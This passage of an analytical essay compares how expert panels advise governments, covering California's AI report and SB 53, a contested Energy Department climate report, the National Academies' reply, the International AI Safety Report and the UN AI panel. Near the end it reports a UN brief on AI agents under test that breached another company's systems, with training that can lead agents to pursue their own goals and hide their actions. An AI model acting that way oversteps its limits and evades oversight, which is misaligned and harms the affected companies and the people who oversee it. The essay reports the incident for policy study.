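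The law follows the report less closely on outside checking. The report names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the key instruments for transparency, but the law's version of that sentence leaves out third-party evaluations. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but legislators removed an earlier requirement for independent audits from 2030, although no new evidence against audits had appeared. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The committee's analysis attributes these cuts, and a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, to efforts to address opponents' concerns.

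SB 53 follows only some of the report's advice on which companies to cover. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making a model) as the only test, and they are wary of ordinary measures of company size. The law nevertheless uses compute alone to decide which developers it covers, and it places heavier duties on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues also urged lawmakers to keep such thresholds easy to revise, and the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider three factors taken from the report: how early a company can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

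It is hard to say how much of this the panel caused. California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes at length a letter in which Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, matched the report's recommendations to the bill's provisions. But a sponsor has a strong incentive to invoke a respected panel's authority. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* shows that the bill also dropped the most contested parts of SB 1047, such as the required shutdown capability and penalties tied to the cost of computing. Those changes alone might have won Newsom over. In their joint comment on the signing, in California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the three leads said cautiously that the law moves "towards" the report's principles. The report's most likely effect was to give a governor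 and a senator who had fought over the previous bill a text that both could cite.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed the bill, called the bill's definition of catastrophic risk vague and its paperwork impractical. None of the association's objections in the legislature's analysis concerned the panel's membership or methods, which is a small piece of evidence that people trusted the panel.

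### The Energy Department's climate report

A federal panel on climate change met a very different reception the same summer. The Trump administration wanted to rescind the endangerment finding, the EPA's 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding is the legal basis for regulating those gases.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright assembled four scientists and an economist to write a report on climate change. All five had expressed scepticism about leading assessments of climate impacts, according to Zhang (2025), in *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*. They worked in secret for months, meeting at least 18 times, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The department published their report on 29 July 2025. According to the Department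 of Energy's *Climate* (2025), the report's main conclusions are that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed, that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good, and that US historical data do not support claims of more frequent or intense hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts.

The EPA cited the report in its proposal to rescind the finding, published in the Federal Register on 1 August. But the Department of Energy's *Notice of availability* (2025) calls the report a draft and asks for public comments by 2 September, so the EPA was relying on it before the comment period had ended.

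Many of them thought it was not. The climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp led a line-by-line critique with contributions from more than 85 scientists. The American Meteorological Society accused the five of picking data to support their findings. It also said they were unrepresentative of climate scientists and lacked the expertise to capture the full range of evidence.

Judith Curry, one of the five, replied that these were political complaints. She pointed out that the society's own standards call for authors who reflect the full range of defensible views, and argued that policymakers need to know about disagreements that a search for consensus tends to hide. Large assessments can indeed obscure dissent, and a short paper by critics is an easy way to expose it. But five critics don't represent the full range of views any better than five defenders would. A minister can learn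 the objections from such a paper, but not how strong they are against the rest of the evidence, which the EPA needed to know before it acted. The report would have caused less trouble as an openly one-sided challenge to the next National Climate Assessment, whose authors the administration had dismissed that April.

Wright disbanded the group on 3 September without retracting the report. Curry said its members would carry on independently and revise it.

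### The National Academies' reply

On 7 August the National Academies announced a fast-track study of the evidence since 2009 (Lowry, 2025, *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence*). The Academies usually respond to requests from agencies or Congress, but they began this study without a government request and paid for it from their own endowment, according to Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science*. They wanted to finish before 22 September, when the EPA would stop taking comments on its proposal.

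The National Academies published their report on 17 September, after 41 days. The launch slides, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), list a committee of 16 chaired by Shirley Tilghman of Princeton, 15 outside reviewers, and two people who oversaw the review. One committee member had retired from Chevron and another from the engine maker Cummins. The committee used peer-reviewed studies, existing assessments and more than 200 public comments, and gave priority to direct observations. It concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had become even stronger.

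Before publication, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, argued that nobody could properly write and review such a study by 22 September. It suspected that provisional members were already drafting while the public was still commenting on whether they should serve, so even members who were later removed would have influenced the text. The Academies did produce a reviewed report in time, but the objection about drafting is harder to dismiss. Even if they had named the provisional committee on the day of the announcement, the usual 20 days for comment would have left only three weeks for writing, review and revision. Some of the work very probably overlapped with the comment period. That weakens the check on members but doesn't remove it, because the Academies could still have replaced a biased member and reopened that person's sections.

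James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, called the study "a blatant partisan act". He complained that the panel's members were biased and that private donors' money had paid for the work. The Academies answered that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to consider their input, and that using the endowment protected the study's independence. Funding the study themselves did prevent a sponsor from putting pressure on it, but it also let the Academies choose when to intervene.

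### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a group of outsiders for advice. S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025) summarizes the act as requiring balanced viewpoints and public meetings. An agency normally has to file a charter defining the committee's purpose before the committee can meet, announce each meeting in the Federal Register at least 15 days ahead, let the public attend, and make the committee's records available.

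None of these steps takes very long, but together they can delay a panel that has to report quickly. A panel with six weeks to report could spend more than a third of that time waiting for its first public meeting. The wait gives outsiders a chance to object to an unbalanced panel before it has written anything. Choosing a balanced membership also takes time, because the agency has to find people who disagree with one another and are free at short notice.

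Wright's department skipped these steps. Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued on 12 August 2025. The government argued that the panel fell under an exception for groups that meet only to exchange facts or information with an official. Judge William Young rejected that argument on 17 September, the day the Academies published their report, according to the docket in Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025). He ruled that the five authors had given advice on climate policy, and that taking in one set of comments on a draft was not an exchange of information.

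The Justice Department later stopped contesting the claim that the group had broken transparency law. In December, Young ordered the Energy Department to release the group's records, as E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reported. In January 2026, he ordered it to name the federal employees who had reviewed the draft. Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) quotes his 30 January declaration that the group "was a Federal Advisory Committee". Friedman reported in the New York Times that the department had not denied failing to hold open meetings or to assemble a balance of views.

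The plaintiffs won too late to use the records in their comments on the EPA's proposal, because Young had refused in September to order the records' immediate release. He issued his final judgment six months after the report and more than four months after the comment period closed. He declared the breach and accepted that disclosing the records had made up for the secrecy, but he did not withdraw the report. An agency that cares mainly about getting a document out before a decision may find that outcome acceptable.

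Federal agencies can get advice quickly under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. A committee that already has a charter and members only has to announce its next meeting. A separate section of the Act covers the National Academies and lets their committees deliberate in private, as long as the public can comment on the members and attend most information-gathering meetings. The Act does not apply to states, so California's working group published its draft voluntarily.

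### Why some quick panels are trusted

| | California working group | Energy Department group | National Academies committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The governor chose three leads, who brought in others | The energy secretary | The Academies |
| Authors and advisers | 23 | 5 | 16 |
| Time taken | Eight and a half months | A few months | 41 days |
| Outside scrutiny before the final text | 24 expert reviewers and over 60 submissions on a public draft | Federal employees commented before publication; the public did so afterwards | 15 expert reviewers; over 200 public comments as evidence |

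Many scientists rejected the Energy Department's report, whose five authors all leaned the same way and worked without outside critics until publication. Speed doesn't explain the rejection, because the Academies' committee was the fastest of the three. Selection by a politician doesn't fully explain it either. Newsom chose his leads as personally as Wright chose his authors, and Li had opposed the bill that Newsom was vetoing, but her group then took comments from prominent supporters of that bill.

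Openness mattered too, though perhaps less in the form the Act emphasises. The Academies' committee deliberated in private, and few scientists minded. Outsiders knew who was on it, what question it was trying to answer and who had reviewed the result. This information also helped its opponents, since Comer could hardly have complained about particular members without knowing their names.

The conclusions probably also affected trust. California's panel made moderate recommendations that a governor and much of the industry could accept, while the Energy Department's authors contradicted most of their field. Some critics would have rejected that report however carefully it was prepared, just as Comer attacked the Academies' study before he could read it. Medical researchers have compared quick and full reviews of the same question, but these three cases differ in too many ways to show how much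 each safeguard contributed.

The clearest difference is whether outside criticism came before the government acted. California's legislators had the final report, with its corrections, three months before they passed SB 53. The EPA built its proposal on a text that outside scientists had not yet seen, so their criticism came too late to improve the advice behind it. Lack of time is a poor excuse, since the Academies fitted 15 reviewers into 41 days. A panel with only a day or two, as SAGE sometimes had, may have to give its advice before outsiders can review it, but it can still publish its members' names and its reasoning within days.

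## The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, the large assessment that the UK government commissioned at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Each edition covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks. The sections of the 2026 edition also describe what has changed since the year before, what makes the subject hard for policymakers, and where evidence is missing.

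### Who writes it and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published on 1 February 2024, set out the rules for producing the report. The IPCC was one of the models for these rules, according to the UK government's announcement, but they give governments far less power than the IPCC does. The chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording.

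The chair also appoints the senior advisers, who guide the writers and comment on drafts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, 28 other writers and 24 senior advisers. The advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. About 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominate one member. Some members are professors, others are civil servants, and Japan's nominee is a senior executive at Sony. Bengio chairs the panel, which must meet at least twice for each report and gives only technical feedback. A government can therefore raise objections with the writers, but it can't veto any of the text. Members are also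 responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

The secretariat is based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and partly at Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works. The secretariat handles recruitment, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

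The government wrote these rules only for the interim report and the first full edition, and the rules call for a revision before any further reports. In July 2025, when planning for the second edition was ending, the government's web page still offered the 2024 rules, and the only change recorded in its update log was to the list of panel members. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 arrangement slightly differently, saying that the writing team jointly had full discretion over the content and that the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Both can be true if the chair rarely overrules anyone, but outsiders cannot check how often that happens.

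### From first draft to publication

The panel helped shape the interim report's scope and later commented on a full draft. Bengio kept companies out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest, and only a few civil society organisations contributed. In a closing note to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) conceded that the six-month schedule had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly", and invited companies and civil society groups to send evidence for the next version. Representatives of both reviewed the first full edition. Under the rules, it was due in the last quarter of 2024, but writing ended on 5 December and the report was published on 29 January 2025, in time for a summit in Paris.

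Planning for the second edition ran from February to July 2025. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and the writers then combined these into a single draft for a second round of review. The panel and the senior advisers commented on it, as did representatives of 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The acknowledgements also name about 70 informal reviewers. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi.

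Bengio and colleagues give the order of the two review rounds but not their dates. The rules don't require the team to publish reviewers' comments or the writers' replies, though the IPCC publishes both. An outsider can see who reviewed the report but not what the reviewers objected to or whether their objections changed the report.

| | Interim report | First full edition | Second full edition |
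|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Length | About 90 pages before the references | 298 pages | 220 pages |
| Evidence cut-off | Not stated; one source dates from May 2024 | 5 December 2024, when writing ended | End of November 2025 |
| Publication lag | Under a month for that source | About eight weeks | About nine weeks |

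The page counts for the full editions come from Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. BISI also counts 1,451 references in the second edition, about a tenth as many as in the IPCC's 2021 volume. The safety report's publication lag is about a third of that volume's. Papers that appeared shortly before the cut-off probably had less outside review than older ones, because the writers were already revising the draft by then.

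In the eight weeks between the end of writing and the publication of the first full edition, OpenAI released early test results for o3, a model that did much better than any earlier one on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) discusses these results in a chair's note at the front, which also mentions R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Bengio wrote that readers should bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished their risk assessments. The note did not change the chapters or revise the assessment of any particular risk, and it was the chair's own statement, whereas the chapters had been through the full review.

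### How the report records dissent

Bengio and the secretariat try to get the panel to agree on the content. If they fail, Bengio decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

One of the 32 panel members, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used this right in the interim report to record a concern that its tone was too negative. Seoighe noted that the report did say the future of AI is not predetermined, but that its language could leave the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and policymakers might then take less notice of it. In a second entry, Seoighe asked for future editions to cover effects on education, democracy and the supply of information, along with the regulations that could reduce the risks, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a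 significant omission.

These objections had mixed results. The first full edition added a sentence near the front saying that in most applications, most of the time, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. That may have been a response to Seoighe, though Bengio does not say so. Despite the request for wider coverage, the 2026 edition covers fewer subjects than the one before.

Neither of the two full editions lists an appendix of differing views in its contents. Panel members may have been satisfied, or they may have decided that adding a paragraph at the back of a long report wasn't worth the effort. Most disagreement now appears in the chapters, which describe disputes among researchers. On jobs, for instance, the 2026 edition reports that some economists expect new work to offset losses, while others think automation could substantially reduce employment and wages. This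 is more useful to an official than knowing which country's nominee objected. But it does not replace the dissent rule, because the writers decide how to describe a dispute even when a panel member disagrees with them.

### The United States drops out

The United States had a Commerce Department nominee on the panel for the interim report and the first full edition, and the July 2025 membership list still included a US nominee. The 2026 edition does not list the United States. The other 29 countries all stayed, including China, India, France and the UK, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The report's publicity refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only if the count includes the three organisations.

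Bengio said that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department gave no explanation. At the New Delhi summit that month, according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and complained of obsessions with risk. The safety report does not regulate AI or recommend policies, so it seems more likely that the Trump administration declined out of a general distrust of international bodies than because it disliked the content, though Kratsios's complaint about risk would apply to the content too.

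A government that backs the report commits to very little. It nominates an expert, and the report carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported the work. The lack of US government support also lost the 2026 report little American expertise. At least ten of its writers work at US universities or research organisations, and the largest US developers reviewed the draft. The lack of support matters more for the report's standing in Washington. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and a US official who dislikes a finding can now point out that the US government did not support the report.

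Relations with the British host have since improved. The administration has withdrawn its request that US developers not share new models with the AI Security Institute before release, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The change concerns testing and doesn't put an American back on the panel.

### The key updates

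By autumn 2025, the first full edition was out of date in ways that mattered to governments. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains why an update was published between editions. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours. Three leading developers also released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make biological or similar weapons. The next annual edition would have reported these changes many months late.

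The team published the first key update on 15 October 2025. It covered capabilities and what they mean for risks. The second followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists two lead writers, 11 other writers and 23 senior advisers. The chair, panel and secretariat had the same roles as in the full report, and the panel again gave only technical feedback. The update had far fewer outside reviewers. Its acknowledgements thank three people for comments, whereas the full report names about 70 individuals and 48 organisations. Outside review of the first update may have been broader, since *First key update* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) credits four Australian organisations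 with contributing to that update.

A key update also covers much less. The second update, for example, leaves out society's ability to absorb and recover from harm because the annual edition was going to cover it. A narrow question let an existing team work quickly, but the update received less outside criticism before publication.

The time an update saves depends on when it comes out. The first appeared sixteen weeks before the next full edition and the second only ten, and some of the second's findings, such as the number of companies with published safety frameworks, soon reappeared in the annual text. Policymakers would probably have gained more from an update in the spring or early summer of 2025, when the January edition was becoming outdated and the next was still many months away. The late updates may still have helped the writers, who could reuse the material.

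### A narrower scope

The first full edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second dropped them to focus on what Bengio and colleagues call "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Seoighe's complaint about missing subjects is therefore stronger than it was in 2024.

Bengio and colleagues reply that careful assessment is most valuable where scientists know least, because the evidence dilemma is worst there, and that other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel, can cover wider effects on society. The second point was weak in February 2026, when the UN panel had not yet met, but it has since become more convincing. In July the panel, which Bengio co-chairs, published a preliminary report on subjects including human rights, democracy, education and the environment, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report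 on AI governance* (2026) describes.

The safety report also no longer has sections on market concentration or the global divide in AI research. In 2024, Bengio had singled out the unequal distribution of AI's benefits as a subject that needed more depth. It is also one of the subjects poorer countries care about most, so losing the section on the divide makes the report less relevant to them.

The second edition had a narrower scope and a main text nearly a third shorter, but it still appeared about a year after the first. However, the same people also wrote two key updates that year, and might not have managed them alongside a longer report. People are also more likely to read a shorter text.

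### Mostly wealthy countries

The panel's membership originated with the guest list for the Bletchley Park summit. Roughly 11 of the 29 countries on the panel for the 2026 edition are low- or middle-income, among them India, Brazil, Indonesia and the Philippines. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African members. Under the 2024 rules, the organisers should reconsider the membership after each AI summit. They have added the OECD, but no country has joined since the interim report, and one has left.

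The writing team is less geographically varied than the panel. Almost all the writers who list an institution work in North America or Europe. The main exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Beijing-based Concordia AI. The team's make-up matters more than the panel's because the writers decide which studies to include and what to say about them, while panel members respond to a draft.

The organisers have tried to correct the balance through the senior advisers and reviewers. The advisers include scholars at universities in Brazil, Chile and China. For the second edition, the team also consulted more reviewers from poorer countries, including the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda and India's software industry association, NASSCOM. The report also warns that risks may take different forms in different countries. The warning is fair, but an official in Nairobi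 would still have to work out the differences. Recruiting a few writers from African and South Asian institutions would do more, and it would not slow the work much because the chair can appoint writers without government approval.

### One chair and one host government

Few assessments give one person as much control as this one gives Bengio, its chair. He is also prominent among those who warn that AI could threaten humanity's survival, a concern that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, dismisses. Someone who agrees with LeCun could reasonably suspect that Bengio would choose writers who share his views.

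The list of contributors and the text are both evidence against this suspicion. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are well known for doubting that AI will transform society quickly. On loss of control, the risk that probably worries Bengio most, the 2026 edition states that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose it. A chair who was bending the report towards his own fears would be unlikely to allow that statement. Having one person decide also prevents disputes on the panel from delaying publication. The weakness is that the rules give the chair great power but don't say how to choose Bengio's successor, who might use that power less carefully.

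The British government's role raises a similar concern. It picked the chair, owns the copyright and employs most of the secretariat. The rules describe the secretariat's work as administrative, but its staff also sort through the panel's comments and advise Bengio on whom to recruit, which gives them some influence over the content. The AI Security Institute also tests models, and its results are part of the evidence that an assessment of AI has to weigh.

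Bengio answers that the UK agreed to give the scientists complete independence, and there is no sign that it has broken the agreement. Mila's share of the secretariat adds a little protection, and an open licence lets anyone reuse the text. The greater danger is that Britain loses interest. The US National Climate Assessment was required by law, and the Trump administration still dismissed its authors. The safety report appears to rest on an understanding between governments. A new British government could end its support by reassigning nine civil servants. The report might survive, because Bengio and Mila could look for another sponsor, but it would probably miss an edition.

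### Relying on published evidence

The International AI Safety Report summarises research that is already public. It may cite preprints and company documents if they are of high quality, since waiting for journals would make the report much slower. It therefore depends on what developers choose to publish. A reviewer at OpenAI may know that a sentence is already wrong, but can't easily correct it without disclosing a result the company has kept private.

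The report's reference list marks with an asterisk every source that an AI company published, and every preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies. This helps readers see when a claim about a model's safety relies on its developer's own account. But the asterisks don't supply missing evidence, and a company can still influence the report by publishing its good results and keeping the bad ones private.

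The second edition goes slightly beyond summarising. It includes AI capability forecasts that the team developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. These help with questions on which little research exists, but they are still informed guesses. Access to company data might improve them more than adding forecasters would.

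### Still without a permanent home

When the first full edition came out, the UK government (2025) said it would provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed" and Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025. The second edition came from the same chair and two institutions. Governments do not appear to have agreed since then on a new host or a plan for what should follow.

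No key update seems to have followed the February 2026 edition either. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covers a September 2026 event at Daystar University in Kenya, where the organisers were still presenting the February edition, whose evidence was by then more than nine months old. In 2025 the team published its first update when the previous edition's evidence was about ten months old. The field has not slowed since, so the gap in 2026 probably has more to do with money or staff than with need. Some people have proposed running the safety report alongside the UN panel's reports, which might also settle who pays for it.

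## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a permanent mandate, which the International AI Safety Report still lacks. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus. An advisory body to the secretary-general had proposed such a panel in 2024, and governments committed to creating it that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The panel has 40 members, too few to count as a large assessment, but unlike a rapid panel it continues after it has reported.

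### What the resolution fixes

The members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Each year they must summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in a report that informs governments without telling them what to do. They present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings that the same resolution established and that has no regulatory powers. They may also publish thematic briefs when they think it necessary. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, neither the UN nor its member states review or approve the findings. At the IPCC, by contrast, member states must agree on the summary line by line.

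The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. The panel's first report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and chemical and biological misuse involving armed forces, though it discusses what private groups might do with the same technology. This boundary will be awkward to keep, because the same model can find software flaws for a bank or an army.

It is also hard to separate informing from prescribing. In June 2026 the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records that a bloc of developing countries asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio answered that it would not, because recommendations would quickly politicise the panel. Yet in the report itself the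 Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls for more sustained talks between developers, governments and scientists, and describes a UN platform as "one promising option" for hosting them. This advice is mild, but it favours the organisation that houses the panel.

### The argument over a role for governments

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls for the Council on Foreign Relations that the panel's independence from governments was contentious. These countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, through which they could guide its administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies.

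The developing countries wanted a say for a practical reason. Most of them use AI systems that companies elsewhere have built and that their own officials can't inspect, as Ressa acknowledged in June, and they had little reason to assume that an expert body would look after their interests unprompted. But the IPCC's deadlock over its timetable shows that a minority of governments can stall an expert body's work once they have a formal role. The resolution gives governments some influence over who sits on the panel but none over what it writes. The General Assembly appoints the members, the secretary-general must consider nominations from states, and the co-chairs report to the Assembly up to twice a year.

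Governments also failed to agree on detailed rules for how the panel should work. As Oweke explains, this is why Resolution 79/325 is vague on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a meeting of all member states sets these rules. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules as well as apply them. This saves time, but it also lets them decide how strictly to regulate their own conflicts of interest.

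An open call for members ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended 40 of the applicants. The FAQ gives the selection criteria, which include expertise, a range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, but it doesn't state who screened the applications.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the other 74 member states abstaining or not voting. The United States voted against, although it had let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus six months earlier. Its objection probably had little to do with who was appointed, since the White House rejected all global governance of AI that same February. The richer countries had insisted on keeping governments out of the panel's work, but this did not win over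 the United States, the largest of them.

Even so, two of the members are American, and China and Germany have two each. The 40 members come from 37 countries, and 19 are women. Eight are from African countries, and they are authors, unlike the African nominees who advise on the safety report. A member's nationality doesn't show where they work, though, or whose research the panel cites.

### A preliminary report in 120 days

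The panel published its report on 1 July 2026, 120 days after its first meeting on 3 March. Its deadline was the Global Dialogue in Geneva, held shortly afterwards. The UN had announced an "inaugural annual report" for that meeting, but the members decided they could produce only a preliminary one. The first full report is now due in May 2027.

Bengio described the process to the General Assembly in some detail. The members divided the subject among seven working groups:

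- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, technical systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the working groups and chose where they could contribute most. Everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, and a volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule. At a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, the members formed an editorial group, with at least one person from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. They also held more than 60 virtual meetings, but Ressa said they had "roughly a month" to debate the content.

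In Madrid, the panel's members also agreed that each of them could read the whole report at the end of the writing period and either sign off or refuse, and that the panel would record any refusal at the end of the text. Nobody refused. No member, including Bengio, can veto the majority's view, although he has the final say on the separate safety report.

Three people from the United Nations University helped the members with drafting and editing, and answered to the panel on content. Nine officials from other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office, served as rapporteurs, but the acknowledgements do not describe what they did.

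The preliminary report seems to have had no formal peer review. The panel may consult outside experts informally, but in June, when the text was nearly ready for release, Bengio described a mechanism for doing so as something the panel might set up later. The report's closing pages name donors and staff but no outside reviewers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, nevertheless called its findings "independently verified" in a text the United Nations released at the launch. That was an overstatement, because there is no sign that anyone outside the panel had checked the members' judgement.

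The reference list shows signs of haste. It has 386 entries, about a quarter as many as the 2026 safety report, and several works appear two or three times, probably because the working groups compiled their lists separately. But the evidence was recent. One entry is a news story from 1 June, so the gap between the latest evidence and publication was at most a month, compared with about nine weeks for the safety report.

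Ressa told delegates that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", so they should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A firm statement in the report probably has the support of nearly all the members. A weak statement, or none, may mean that the evidence is thin or that the members could not agree, and readers cannot tell which.

### The first thematic brief

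The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It concerns a security incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that can plan and act towards a goal with little human direction.) The panel dates the activity to between May and July, so the brief came out 52 to 82 days after it ended. Without the power to issue briefs, the panel would have had to wait until May 2027 to publish its assessment.

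The members could work fairly quickly because others had already investigated. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, they drew on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models), and wider research.

It is harder to find out who wrote and checked the brief. The web page and the press release attribute it to the panel as a whole and name no individual writers or outside reviewers. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version", which normally means that the UN's editors have not finished with a text, and does not indicate whether anyone has checked the science. Oweke had noted that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The preliminary report apparently had no outside review,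 so it is unclear what less scrutiny would involve. The panel promises to post corrected versions on the same page and to list the earlier ones, so readers will be able to see what has changed.

The panel concluded that stopping the agents on this occasion does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones, because current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

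The brief makes no recommendations, but reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar dangers. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), was blunter, stating that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". World leaders were in New York that week for the General Assembly, and Guterres issued a strong statement of support the same day, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

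Some members were calmer at an event that day. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", as The Straits Times reported in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Barral was answering a question about former AI company employees who had predicted human extinction, not criticising the brief. The two messages are compatible, since the brief gives no odds of disaster, but a minister who read only one of the resulting headlines would have got a very different impression depending on which one it was.

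Barral's job also raises a possible conflict of interest in the brief, because Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI, whose conduct the panel was assessing. The press release does not mention whether members who work for competitors stood aside. Ressa, who has no such job, said much the same as Barral, so there is no reason to attribute Barral's remark to an employer's interests. A published rule on when members must withdraw would have settled the question of conflicts in advance.

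### The brief on building capacity

The second brief came out two months later, just before a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November. It examines what countries need in order to benefit from AI. The summit seems to have determined the brief's date, and this time there was no sudden event for governments to understand.

The subject was not among the possible briefs the panel had listed in July, which included the environment and child safety. But it is close to a question the developing countries' bloc had asked in June about how the panel would address the gap between richer and poorer countries. The panel may have been responding to that question or to the interests of the summit's host. If so, governments can affect what the panel studies without controlling the text, which seems a reasonable amount of influence.

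The panel found that countries can develop AI capacity without training frontier models, by using existing systems, adapting openly available models or building narrower tools of their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). It judged that work on data has the most reuse value of any investment in AI capacity, although it currently attracts the least money. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, adds that tools for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. It also reports that models perform much worse in many under-represented languages, and that their safety protections are easier to get around in some of them. Countries can check for these problems with tests that native speakers help to write.

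Xinhua reports the panel's view that countries taking these other routes can "sidestep many AI risks", which fits poorly with the September brief. The claim is plausible for risks that come from using a system, such as a bad translation in a clinic. But the panel had warned in September that a failure at one company could spread across borders, and a country cannot avoid that danger by choosing modest tools for its own hospitals. An official would need to read both briefs to see this limit.

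The two subjects also differ in urgency. Governments could clearly use an early account of the OpenAI incident, even an imperfect one. Advice on data, skills and institutions will be about as useful in a few months, so the panel could send such a brief to outside reviewers and lose little except the chance to publish before a summit.

### The dispute over independence

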